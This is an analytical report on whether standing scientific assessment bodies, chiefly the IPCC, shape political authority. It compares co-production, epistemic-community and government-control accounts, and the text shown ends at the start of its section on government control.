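# Do standing scientific assessment bodies shape the political authority they advise?

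## What a standing assessment body is, and what it would mean for one to shape authority

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that a group of experts writes to tell decision-makers what is known about a problem and how certain it is. Often a government commissions a single assessment, but for some problems governments have set up permanent organisations that produce them repeatedly. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published reports on global warming, its effects and the possible responses since 1990. A similar body exists for biodiversity, and since 2023 governments have set up scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI).

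The IPCC advises governments but cannot pass a law, set a tax or close a power station. Its permanent advice might still change their authority by affecting which problems they believe they can manage, whose judgement they rely on, and which rules follow. Scholars disagree about whether it does, partly because assessment bodies describe their own role so modestly. Esguerra and Beck, in *The Politics of Global Environmental Expertise*, study the political authority of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, although both claim to be neutral and non-prescriptive. *Boundary Objects*, a chapter on how the IPCC connects scientists with policymakers, describes how people still believe in a clear line between science and policy even though the panel's everyday practice keeps crossing it. There would be little to investigate if scientists only reported and governments only ruled. But if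 the two roles do mix, it is also unclear who influences whom, because governments created the panel and sit on it.

### The terms

Târziu (2024) notes in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* that the literature uses "assessment" in at least three ways: for the expert organisation, the process of reviewing, and the resulting document. Two of the essay's five reviewers in open peer review did not approve it, but this distinction is useful. Here "assessment" means the process of reviewing, and "assessment body" means the organisation that conducts it.

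Târziu cites a count of more than 140 assessments since the late 1970s, which differ in scope, detail, how closely they discuss particular policies, and whether they contain new research. A 1982 report on carbon dioxide, edited by William C. Clark, surveyed existing knowledge. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment presented new research in its 1986 report, and the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in the United States did both in 1991. The IPCC surveys existing knowledge. According to MeteoSwiss, the Swiss federal weather office, it conducts no research of its own, relies on published and peer-reviewed work, and identifies options for action without prescribing a policy.

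A standing assessment body is a permanent organisation with a mandate to assess scientific knowledge repeatedly. Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, who headed the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in the early 1980s, called for machinery to maintain "regular critical scientific appraisal" of climate research. That regularity distinguishes a standing body from a one-off commission, which answers its question and dissolves. In 2010, for example, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The task ended once the council had delivered its recommendations and the panel's governments had debated them. A standing body can return to a question and correct itself, and researchers and officials can plan around its next report.

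A national academy of sciences is also permanent, but its members are scientists who elect one another. It takes questions from every field and mainly advises one country, and foreign governments do not negotiate the wording of its reports.

A regulator differs more deeply from an assessment body because it holds a different kind of authority. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A doctor has theoretical authority because a diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A legislature that sets a speed limit has practical authority because drivers then have a duty to obey it. Similarly, a regulator that caps exposure to a chemical gives firms a duty to comply, while an assessment body that finds harm at that level of exposure appears to give them only a reason to believe the harm exists.

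In this report, political authority means a recognised right to decide for others, or to state with binding effect what the problem is. Whether a right is recognised depends on how people behave. Philosophers distinguish de facto authority, which people generally obey because many of them think it has the right to rule, from authority that really has that right. This report uses the de facto sense, and whether anyone ought to defer to a scientific panel is a separate question.

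The second half of the definition covers cases between a doctor's advice and a legislature's law. Suppose a treaty obliges its members to use a panel's estimate in their accounts. They must then use the number whether or not they find it convincing. Most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directives also create duties because of their source, regardless of their content. Trust alone would not give a panel this power, since patients trust doctors without being obliged to follow their advice. The panel's judgment acquires political force when someone makes a rule requiring others to act on it.

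### How the IPCC makes a report

The "Panel" in the IPCC's name is an assembly of governments. It has 195 member countries, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* explains that any member of the UN or the WMO may join, and that the members take all major decisions in plenary. Three working groups cover physical science, impacts and responses. Each has a Bureau, a small elected committee that runs the work between plenaries. Volunteer scientists from outside this structure write the reports, and the IPCC (2018) publishes detailed rules for them.

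Work on a report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate participants, the relevant Bureau chooses among them, and those chosen draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. For the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), now in preparation, experts drafted the outlines in Kuala Lumpur and governments considered them at a plenary in Hangzhou. The schedule has been harder to settle, and in December 2026 governments again postponed a decision on it, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

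Governments, observer organisations and the Bureaux next nominate authors. The working group's Bureau selects the authors and may add experts it knows through their publications. Under the rules, each team should aim to cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with people who have worked for the IPCC before, balance men and women, and include at least one and normally two or more experts from developing countries. A government therefore cannot appoint an author by itself.

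The authors write a first draft from the available literature. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality. When conflicting views each have significant support, they must set out each view and the arguments for it. They use a fixed vocabulary to state their confidence in a finding, based on the strength of the evidence and how much studies agree.

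Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, while governments receive a copy for information. The second draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short opening section that most officials are likely to use. Each government returns a single integrated set of comments. The authors respond in writing to every comment on both drafts, and the panel later publishes the responses (IPCC, 2024). Two to four Review Editors per chapter check that the authors have taken the comments into account. Governments then comment in writing once more, on the summary only.

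At the end, delegates meet to approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room. The session lasts several days and works by consensus of all member states, as the German climate service centre GERICS explains. Any government may ask for different wording, and the lead authors are responsible for keeping the summary consistent with the chapters behind it. Once a working group has approved a summary, the full Panel can record disagreements and accept the text but cannot change it.

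The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, and the names are easy to confuse:

| Level | What governments do | Which texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings; overview chapters of methodology reports |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line | The full working group reports |

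Lead authors remain responsible for the content of the chapters, and the cover of a full report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". But after acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to bring it into line with the summary that the delegates approved.

In its factsheet on approval, the IPCC (2024) describes government endorsement as "underpinning the report's authority". De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, argues that approval makes member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the summary's content. This complicates any claim about influence, because the governments that later cite a summary helped to word it. A phrase that policymakers appear to have taken from the panel may have come from a government delegation.

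### Three senses of "shape"

People who disagree about whether the IPCC shapes political authority sometimes mean different things by the phrase. It helps to separate three claims and ask what an observer would expect to see if each were true.

In sense (a), the body determines what becomes a governance object, which is something people have set apart, measured and described so that governments can treat it as theirs to manage. The global climate is an example. People experience weather in particular places, and it takes measurement and modelling to combine many local climates into one system with one average temperature that policy might hold down. Allan makes this type of claim in *Producing the Climate* (2016), arguing that the climate took on a geophysical form in global governance, when it could have taken a bioecological one, because of how states and scientists interacted.

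If (a) is true of a standing body, its categories and units should appear in treaties and laws that previously lacked them. Governments that dislike the resulting policies should still argue in those units, and officials should revise their definitions after the body redefines the problem. If (a) is false, officials will have used the same categories before the body wrote anything, or they will keep their old ones after it redefines the problem. The order of events is better evidence than a resemblance between a report and a law, which proves little because governments agree the report's outline and may have asked for the category themselves.

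In sense (b), the body changes who has standing to speak or decide. Hughes, in the *Introduction* to a book-length study of the IPCC, asks who has the power to define climate change for a collective response, and what that power consists of. If (b) is true, people and institutions should gain or lose a hearing because of their relation to the body. A science ministry might win a seat in talks that the foreign ministry used to run alone. A court might treat the panel's findings as settled and decline to hear rival experts, or a country that supplied few authors might find that other delegations take its objections less seriously. If (b) is false, the same ministries and powerful states will speak and decide before and after, the body's membership will reflect their existing ranking, and a negotiator will be able to reject its findings without consequence.

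At the IPCC's plenary in Busan in October 2010, Hughes logged and timed each intervention to see how unequally countries took part. This method measures a country's standing inside the panel. Its standing in the negotiations outside requires separate evidence, since a country could dominate the panel but have little influence in those negotiations.

Sense (c) is that the body changes which decisions governments make. This is the most familiar sense and probably the hardest to test, because it depends on what governments would have done without the reports. If (c) is true, one might find a government that reversed its position to match a report's findings while its costs and its voters' opinions stayed much the same. One might also find that governments chose differently on two similar problems, only one of which had a standing body. If (c) is false, decisions will follow prices, elections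 and alliances, and ministers will use the reports mainly to justify choices they had already made. Citations cannot settle the question, because governments could cite the reports in either case. Timing can also mislead, because governments tend to set up such bodies when they are already worried, and they may act soon after a report more because of that worry than because of the report.

A body could shape authority in one of these senses but not the others. Every government might adopt a panel's measure of a problem and then carry on as before, which would be (a) without (c). A report that persuades ministers to ban a chemical shapes authority only in sense (c), because it changes their decision but not who decides or what they can decide. This is influence over an authority that stays the same, so anyone who claims that assessment bodies help to make the political order they advise needs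 evidence for (a) or (b).

There are three competing views of what that evidence will show. The first, which Jasanoff (2004) calls co-production in *States of Knowledge*, is that people develop knowledge of the world together with ways of governing it, and each supports the other. The second, Peter Haas's, starts from authorities that already exist. As Hughes summarises it in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared causal beliefs and values, helps states identify their interests and frame the issue when they are uncertain. The third, more sceptical view is that governments keep the panels under control. Hughes's *Politics of Approval* lists the points at which they can try to do so: the election of the Bureau, the outline, the nomination of authors, the review, and the final session on the summary.

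## The view that knowledge and political order are made together

Co-production is the broadest of the three views. Jasanoff argues that people's ways of knowing the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. A society cannot function without knowledge, which itself cannot survive without social support, such as rules about whose word to trust and institutions that check results. This goes further than saying that a report sometimes changes a minister's mind, which even someone who thinks experts only inform governments can accept.

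Jasanoff's field, science and technology studies, examines how scientists and engineers work and how their work affects society. Its scholars had often called scientific facts "socially constructed". She avoids the phrase because it suggests that social interests come first and findings follow from them. She wants scholars to explain where those interests came from before using them to explain science. She also rejects the opposite view, that scientists make discoveries and society adapts.

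One of Jasanoff's examples comes from colonial Mauritius, where the historian William Storey studied the sugar trade. Small planters there grew a cane called Uba, which was heavy but poor in sugar. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for it, and the planters rioted. The British government gave them new hybrid canes, whose high yields removed the cause of the dispute. In Jasanoff's view, the choice of cane had settled who profited from sugar, and the government changed that arrangement by introducing the hybrids.

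"Co-production" also has an unrelated meaning, which Durose, Perry and Richardson define as a reciprocal exchange between stakeholders that leads to results they could not reach separately. They note that critics find the concept messy. A climate scientist who designs a study with farmers is co-producing research in this sense. In *To be inclusive, you need more voices*, a 2014 Future Earth interview, Jasanoff jokingly calls this the "Miramax" version, after the long list of contributors in a film's credits. People can choose whether to do this kind of co-production, but co-production in her own sense happens "like it or not", so a panel that shut out every farmer and business would still be engaged in it.

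### Four routes

Jasanoff names four things that people make as they align knowledge and social order: identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Her book applies these categories to elephants, intelligence tests, courtroom witnesses and the climate.

Identities help people restore order when something unfamiliar appears, because they settle who somebody is and what others can expect of them. Jasanoff suggests that once people recognise the earth as an enclosed space with finite resources, they have to imagine themselves as global citizens. A person who accepts that identity can regard a coal plant on another continent as their concern.

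Institutions supply familiar routines for checking evidence and handling disagreement. When the IPCC first met, in November 1988, its participants had not yet agreed which routines applied. The United States assumed the panel was a policymaking body and sent more than twenty people under a State Department leader. Germany's weather office ignored the invitation until the week before, then passed it to a research committee, which sent one academic. He soon asked the German embassy for a diplomat. The delegates eventually combined peer review from science with a plenary of governments from diplomacy.

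Discourses are shared ways of talking about a problem. In the usual language of climate policy, a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi in 1991, objected that this treated emissions from a rich household's third car the same as those from a poor farmer's rice paddy. Their manifesto distinguished "luxury" from "subsistence" emissions. Jasanoff told Future Earth that they were attaching a moral judgement to a physical term. The neutral language also has political consequences, because traders can buy and sell carbon on a world market only if they ignore where it came from.

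Representations are the models, maps and statistics that stand in for something too large to see. The main climate example is the general circulation model, a computer simulation of how air moves around the planet. Such models, which the historian Paul Edwards calls a "world in a box", are central to the most detailed co-productionist account of the IPCC.

### From local weather to a global system

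That account comes from *Climate Science and the Making of a Global Political Order* (Miller 2004), a chapter of Jasanoff's book. Clark Miller asks why so many people began to describe problems as global in the late 1980s. Political scientists had explained the growth of global institutions by new technology, closer ties between countries and problems that no state could solve alone. Miller replies that these trends had been building for a long time, and that malaria, the world wars and radioactive fallout had once seemed just as worldwide, so something else must explain the timing.

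For most of the twentieth century, he argues, meteorologists treated climate as the sum of local weather. The US Department of Agriculture's 1941 yearbook called the climate of a place "merely a build-up of all the weather from day to day". In 1978 Robert White, chief of the US National Weather Service, still defined climate as the statistics of weather over two weeks or more. On this definition, each region has its own climate and the global climate is only an average of them.

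In a 1966 report, the US National Academy of Sciences treated carbon dioxide as one local influence on climate among many, alongside cities, smog, forest clearance and supersonic aircraft. Even the more extreme estimates gave a warming of a few degrees, generally less than five or ten, and the Academy remarked that past natural changes had been catastrophic in some places without stopping the advance of civilisation. It saw no global risk in warming of a similar size to the 1.5 to 4.5 degrees that the IPCC, when Miller wrote, expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This is Miller's best evidence that the size of the predicted warming did not by itself make climate a problem for world politics, although scientists had also become surer by then that the warming was real.

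The second step is the redefinition of climate. Climate modellers began to represent the atmosphere, oceans, vegetation and ice as a single system, and Academy reports of 1979 and 1982 were the first to discuss carbon dioxide separately from the human activities that alter local weather. Miller finds a small sign of the change in the title of a 1979 conference on "statistical climatology", since the adjective had been unnecessary when all climatology was statistical.

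The new picture had opponents. Another Academy report, in 1983, warned that the "CO2 problem" looked intractable if treated as global pollution. It instead described many separate changes in rainfall, river flow and sea level, which people would adapt to as they did to other stresses. Experts could evidently choose between the two descriptions, and they knew that the choice had political consequences.

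Third, the global description made the climate a matter for world politics. A change in one region's rainfall does not obviously require a world body, but damage to one shared system gives every country an interest in what the others emit. In Miller's words, the new view brought the atmosphere "into line with assumptions about the jurisdiction of international institutions". The IPCC, which governments created in 1988, took the climate system as its central idea. Its working groups described the system first, then the effects of disturbing it, and finally the responses that states might include in a treaty. (Allan's history of the climate as a governance object covers the same shift.)

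In the last step, the new institutions and this knowledge add to each other's standing. When only a few American and European scientists spoke of a global climate, political leaders elsewhere had reason to be suspicious. The IPCC could present the idea as the view of scientists from all over the world. According to its 1992 supplement, the work involved 118 scientists from 22 countries who contributed to the background papers, 380 reviewers from 63 countries, and 130 delegates from 47 countries at the meeting that agreed the text. On that basis, the panel called the document an authoritative statement of international scientific opinion.

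The panel also gained credibility from being kept out of the negotiations on the climate convention. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, wanted the IPCC to conduct them. Developing countries refused, because they regarded poverty and development as political questions that a technical body should not settle. The UN General Assembly set up a separate negotiating committee, and developing countries' criticism of the panel then eased. In late 1991 the IPCC extended the peer-review rules of its physical science group to the groups on impacts and responses, where scientists had complained of political bargaining. Miller concludes that the panel helped draw the line between science and politics on which its own authority rested. He treats the IPCC as both a product and a cause of the global view, and does not try to establish which came first.

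Eighteen years later, in *Re-imagining the IPCC*, Miller put the conclusion more boldly. He credits the panel with helping to create a new kind of global knowledge, a new class of institutions to produce it, and a new form of politics that seeks global policies for global problems. The knowledge bears on what counts as governable (sense a), and the institutions and politics bear on who may speak or decide (sense b).

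The support for this larger claim is uneven. Miller cites a survey of 1.2 million people in 50 countries, 64 per cent of whom called climate change a global emergency. Respondents did not say where they had got the idea, and heatwaves or campaigners may have done more than the IPCC to spread it. Miller also describes how conservation scientists asked for a body like the IPCC and the World Health Organization began to speak of "global health risks", but important states saw a threat to their sovereignty and resisted both. Describing a problem as global is therefore not enough by itself to produce a global authority.

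### A description or a cause?

Jasanoff calls co-production an "idiom", meaning a vocabulary for interpreting events, and does not claim that it is a full theory. She writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". In a 2019 lecture in Ottawa, she was still cautioning scholars against using it as an explanation, according to an account published by LSE.

This modesty makes the thesis impossible to refute, because it offers only a vocabulary, but it also means the thesis can't serve as evidence. The vocabulary is also very flexible. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) applies it to the idea of a "post-truth" age. Since it fits both sugar cane and post-truth politics, it will probably fit the IPCC whatever the panel's real influence. Illustrations add to the problem, because authors naturally pick cases in which knowledge and politics changed together.

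In practice, co-productionists do make causal claims. Jasanoff says that the approach has explanatory power and can answer questions that other social scientists neglect. Miller writes that claims about climate change entered debates about international politics only once people had re-imagined the climate as a global system. Hughes reads Miller the same way in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*. Miller is claiming that this re-imagining was a necessary condition, and that claim can be checked against the record.

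Some of the historical evidence does not fit this view. In the late nineteenth century Svante Arrhenius calculated how far a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise the average global temperature, so scientists had a planetary measure long before they had computer models. In 1979 the first World Climate Conference called on the world's governments to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. Its chair, Robert White, had defined climate as weather statistics only a year earlier. Evidently people could hold this older definition, or at least work alongside those who did, and still want governments everywhere to act.

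Miller could answer that appealing to governments is different from demanding a new global authority, and that the conference led first to a research programme. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows his argument. The global description may have had more effect on the kind of institution governments built than on whether they saw climate as their concern.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. If the new picture succeeded because it matched what people already expected of international organisations, an existing political order helped select the knowledge. Hughes discusses two scholars whose work tends to support this view. Steven Bernstein argues that environmental ideas won wide acceptance only when they fitted a liberal economic order. Maarten Hajer found that a new way of talking about acid rain prevailed while officials largely kept using the old methods to control it.

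Either finding is consistent with Jasanoff's account, in which people use existing institutions to make sense of a new problem and change those institutions as they do so. The IPCC fits this description well, since its founders built an unusual body out of familiar parts. But the claim that science and politics affected each other would be true even if politics had nearly all the influence and science very little.

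### How large is the effect?

Neither Jasanoff nor Miller gives an answer. In Mauritius, the government handed out better canes and also created a board to arbitrate between planters and factories and to stop unlawful deductions from the planters' pay. Jasanoff mentions the board in a note but does not say how much it contributed to the peace.

Jasanoff recognizes the danger of saying that everything is connected, and asks whether her framework can avoid "a mind-numbing holism". She quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin, who observed that gravity acts across the universe, yet one can move a flower without disturbing a star. She uses the remark against theorists who explain events by vast networks of people and things. It also applies to her own approach, because a real connection between a panel and a political order may be too weak to matter.

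Hughes raises a related objection, that Miller describes new global arrangements without examining how unequally countries and institutions share the power to define the problem. Jasanoff herself complained that Bruno Latour, the best-known network theorist, said little about who wins and who loses. Her defenders can point to her use of Agarwal and Narain to show that an apparently neutral unit hides inequality. Miller also reports that developing countries distrusted a "one world" view of climate and that researchers there doubted models that neglected the Indian monsoon. These examples show that the idiom can address inequality, but they do not measure it.

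Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by politics. Brown, in *Politicizing Science*, points out that different conceptions of politics lead researchers to different questions. If choosing a unit of measurement counts as politics, the IPCC is political by definition and the thesis is trivially true. But if political authority means a recognised right, co-productionists have to show that such a right came into being or changed hands.

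### What would count against it

The thesis can be tested once its supporters commit to a particular pattern. Jasanoff reports that some scholars hold a strong version, in which nothing significant happens in science without simultaneous adjustments in society, politics or culture. One clear case of a major scientific redefinition that left institutions, rights and identities unchanged would refute this version. The thesis would also be weakened if a powerful new authority arose without any change in what people knew.

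Jasanoff, in *Co-production*, calls the processes "simultaneous", but the timing need only be approximate, so a gap of a year or two between a scientific change and a political one proves nothing. Miller's account of climate would be wrong if governments had agreed on a world climate authority while their advisers still thought in terms of local weather. It would also be in doubt if scientists had described a global climate system for half a century and political institutions had ignored it.

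Jasanoff (2022) argues in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* that every society has its own ways of testing public knowledge, and that experts must conform to them for their findings to gain broad acceptance. The IPCC uses one set of procedures for the whole world, so on this view its reception should vary a good deal between countries. Distrust in developing countries and American attacks on "UN science" fit that expectation. Miller's survey fits it less well, because at least 61 per cent of respondents in every region called climate change an emergency. But people can believe there is an emergency without trusting the IPCC, so a proper test would require asking them about the panel itself.

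In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, and dismissed the IPCC's conclusions. It soon formally accepted the findings but still opposed the treaty. The administration kept using the panel's description while rejecting the policy, which supports sense (a) and counts against sense (c). Miller argues that the IPCC made this exit possible by separating science from politics. The explanation is plausible, but if joining a treaty and leaving it both confirm co-production, neither is evidence for it. Supporters would have to say in advance which result they expect.

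Finally, the thesis could be right about climate science without applying to standing assessment bodies. By Miller's own account, modellers were already describing a single climate system in the early 1980s, and the creation of the IPCC in 1988 marked the success of that view. The panel then repeated, refined and officially endorsed it. If governments would have adopted the same categories from academy reports and scientific conferences, the permanent body added little. Showing that the panel itself had influence would require finding categories that changed after 1988 because of something it did.

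## The view that experts inform authorities that already exist

In the most familiar account of scientific advice, scientists establish the facts, and politicians use the authority they already have to decide what to do about them. On this view, a minister who reads a report on sea-level rise knows more afterwards, but she has the same powers and the same people can overrule her.

The IPCC describes its work in these terms when it calls its reports policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and what it would cost, but they may not tell governments to adopt one. This restriction partly reflects the limits of expertise. Scientists can model how much land half a metre of sea-level rise would flood, but their expertise cannot determine how much people today should pay to protect those who will live there in 2100. The restriction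 also has a practical basis, because if the panel recommended a carbon tax, member governments that oppose such taxes would have a motive to reject the science along with the advice. There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to governments, since voters can remove ministers but not IPCC authors.

The facts-first model is less accurate as a description of what happens. Peter Haas reviewed the evidence in his *Introduction* to a 1992 issue of *International Organization*. Studies of American policy and regulation had found that scientists had at best a slight and passing influence, although many people had expected them to make policy more rational. When the evidence was ambiguous or the experts disagreed, officials tended to decide on political grounds. Even a technical decision involved "who is to get what in society and at what cost". Governments also guarded their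 independence in technical fields as closely as in security. Haas concluded that experts matter under particular conditions, which he tried to identify.

### Epistemic communities

Haas argues that states facing complex problems frequently do not know their own interests, although theories of international relations often assume that states know and pursue them. For example, a coastal government may want clean beaches and cheap sewage disposal but not know whether the pollution on its shore comes from its own factories or a neighbour's. It then can't tell whether a pollution treaty would help or hurt it. Guessing the neighbour's intentions won't resolve this, because the government doesn't know how the pollution travels or what would reduce it.

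An epistemic community can supply that account. Haas defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for deciding which claims are valid, and a policy project. Most groups lack at least one of these. Economists as a whole, for instance, are only a profession, but Haas thinks a narrower school such as the Keynesians could qualify. Interest groups have a policy project but lack shared causal beliefs. In the negotiations over whaling, he counts the whale biologists as an epistemic community, but not the industry's managers or the environmental campaigners. He expects members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs.

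When officials face a problem they do not understand, they ask experts for advice. The experts explain what causes the problem and who would gain or lose from each response, and officials use this explanation to work out their country's interests. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become part of the routine. If officials in several countries hear the same explanation, their policies converge. Cooperation can then continue even after the powerful states that first pressed for it can no longer enforce it.

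Haas attaches several conditions to expert influence. Officials must be uncertain, and it often takes a crisis to make them realise that they are, although a scientific report can also provide the shock. The experts must largely agree. They also need a foothold in the bureaucracy, because governments have often responded differently to the same evidence. And the experts' beliefs must imply that cooperation is worthwhile. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts informed governments of an emerging consensus that countries would not gain jointly from cooperating, and the effort collapsed.

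Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects how far they follow expert advice. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Leaders may also want advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas replies that experts whom a government brings in for these reasons sometimes push the policy further than the leaders intended.

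### The Mediterranean study

Haas's best-known evidence concerns the Mediterranean Action Plan, an agreement that coastal states negotiated in the mid-1970s in response to growing pollution. In *Do regimes matter?*, Haas (1989) asked why governments complied with it. The experts in his account were mainly ecologists and like-minded officials in the UN Environment Programme and national administrations. Other natural scientists allied with them on pollution control but did not share all their beliefs.

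According to Haas, the plan strengthened these experts' position inside their own governments, and they used it to turn those governments towards new objectives. Algeria and Egypt, for example, were wary of the plan at first, and Algeria's leaders suspected that environmental rules would hold back the country's industry. Both governments came to support the plan once the experts were established in the administration. National policies also grew more alike because experts in different countries were working as a coalition.

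To show that the experts made the difference, Haas compared each government's policy before and after the experts gained influence, and compared countries where they were well established with countries where they were not. His *Introduction* recommends the same design for other cases. It advises researchers to identify the members, establish what they believed from their early writings and testimony, trace whom they advised and when, and look for credible alternatives that their advice closed off. The work is slow, but it tests the explanation, which would fail if governments without such experts had changed course just as quickly.

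The argument's weak point is that governments choose whom to employ. A government already warming to environmental protection will probably both hire ecologists and accept stricter rules, even if the ecologists persuaded nobody. The timing supports the argument only if the experts arrived before the government's views began to change. How much the plan achieved is also uncertain. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, describes its effectiveness as ambiguous, depending on one's viewpoint. Haas was mainly explaining a change in government policy, and governments can agree on policies without making the sea much cleaner.

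It is also unclear how far the result generalises. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A single case can show that experts influenced a government, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Researchers are also more likely to write up a community that succeeded than one that nobody listened to.

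### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A second group of researchers, including William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and David Cash, asked why some assessments change what people do while others go unread. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues trace the difference to three judgements that users make about an assessment. As Denise Lach explained in a talk reported by Maven's Notebook (2018), an assessment is credible if the science stands up to scrutiny by other scientists, for example in peer review. It is salient if it is relevant and timely, and legitimate if people think the process took account of their concerns.

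Users make these judgements, so the same report can rate differently on each of the three depending on who reads it. American officials may find a climate assessment credible and legitimate, while Indian officials who see few Indians among its authors may accept the physics but doubt that anyone considered their situation.

The researchers reached this finding by comparing water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They asked whether differences in how each system connected researchers with users could explain why some worked better. In *Global environmental assessments*, Mitchell (2006) also compares assessments on subjects including biosafety, persistent organic pollutants, and sea-level rise in Maine and Hawai'i. This range is a strength, because a pattern that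 holds for both farmers and treaty negotiators is unlikely to be a quirk of one field. Cash and colleagues still state their conclusion cautiously in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), writing that efforts to apply science are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three qualities at once.

This is hard because raising one quality often lowers another. Another round of peer review makes a forecast more credible, but farmers can't use it if it arrives after they have planted. Inviting fishing crews to help design a stock assessment may make it more legitimate to them but less credible to biologists, who may suspect that the crews want a higher quota. A report that answers a minister's exact question is salient to her, but her opponents may see it as partisan. The qualities can also support each other, as when local participants correct a mistake that outside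 scientists would have missed. But each has to reach some minimum, however strong the others are, so an assessment that everybody considers rigorous can still fail because it came too late.

On this view, the IPCC's elaborate procedures are an attempt to satisfy several audiences at once, though they make the process take years. Expert review supports credibility, and government agreement on the outline supports salience. The rules on authors from developing countries and the approval of the summary support legitimacy, at least among governments. According to Clark and colleagues, institutions use rules of this kind, on participation, framing and scope, to balance the three qualities.

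The finding may be circular. People who have decided to act on a report have a reason to call it credible, and those who have decided to ignore it can complain about the process. Researchers who ask for these judgements afterwards may therefore mistake the effects of influence for its causes. A stricter test would record what users thought of an assessment when it appeared and then follow what they did. The three qualities also do not predict how much influence a report will have, since a government can regard it as credible, salient and legitimate and still find its recommendations too expensive.

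### Were the problem and the decision-maker given?

Critics say this approach starts too late, because it assumes a recognised problem with an authority already in charge of it, and covers only how advice reaches that authority. They argue that if experts helped define the problem or decide which authority should handle it, their most important influence came before they gave that advice. Miller makes a similar argument in a history of the global climate.

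In *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, Hughes collects related objections to Haas's model, which are that it treats science as separable from politics, treats influence as running only from experts to governments, and pays little attention to experts' own interests and to rivalry between groups of them. Peter Newell found that politics affects which findings IPCC authors include, partly because they censor themselves. If that is common, a researcher who finds governments following a report may be overestimating its influence, because its authors had already left out findings that governments would have rejected.

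Defenders can reply that in most of the cases the problem and the decision-maker existed before the experts gave any advice. North Atlantic governments regulated fishing before anyone compared their stock assessments, and farmers in southern Africa worried about drought long before they had El Niño forecasts. The Mediterranean states already had the right to control the sewage and factory waste that left their own shores. The experts changed what these governments and farmers believed and did, but not who had the right to decide. Unlike co-production, this view gives researchers a way to measure the change, because they can compare decisions before and after the advice, or in places with and without it, and do not have to assume that anyone created a new political order.

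Haas is also less naive about knowledge than his critics sometimes suggest. He accepts that people understand the world through categories they have made, but thinks experts can still reach a consensus about a world that exists independently of them, and he calls this position a limited constructivism. He also accepts that experts can change states' goals. He and Jasanoff therefore agree on a good deal, and differ mainly over whether the process also changes the state itself, with its recognised right to decide.

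Haas's own evidence complicates the reply. In his account, the Mediterranean plan gave ecologists a new say in government, which is a modest version of sense (b), even though the ministries they entered belonged to existing states. He also reports that 118 governments set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, so in many countries the office that would receive environmental advice was new. Haas treats this as part of the general growth of government and the spread of technical problems, so it does not show that assessment bodies created the agencies. But researchers should check whether the decision-maker already existed.

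Experts can more often define the problem itself when people cannot see it. Haas says that those who describe reality to governments have great influence, particularly when the physical signs are unclear, and gives the ozone layer as an example. A mayor can see dead fish and fouled beaches without scientific help, but nobody can see the planet's average temperature. The defence therefore works well for fisheries and sewage but less well for climate, where experts had to describe the problem before governments could take charge of it.

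It is also doubtful that the IPCC fits Haas's model. Under its rules, authors should have a range of views, whereas members of an epistemic community share a policy project. The political scientist Matthew Paterson, quoted by Hughes, nevertheless saw the panel as the epistemic community "at its most organised". Haas disagrees. He doubted from the start that expert consensus could drive climate policy, because the United States was resistant and action would be expensive, with the costs falling unequally on countries. He came to think that the panel's design made matters worse, because the governments that the experts were supposed to teach also elect its chair.

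## How governments keep control of the panels

Haas's complaint about the IPCC points to the third view, that governments run the panel and its experts work within limits governments set. States create a scientific body, give it authority and can withdraw it. They agree what it will study, nominate its writers, pay for its meetings, decide the wording of the summary and set the publication date. On this view, any influence the panel seems to have is the influence of the governments that steered it, which they may be using on each other or on their own voters.

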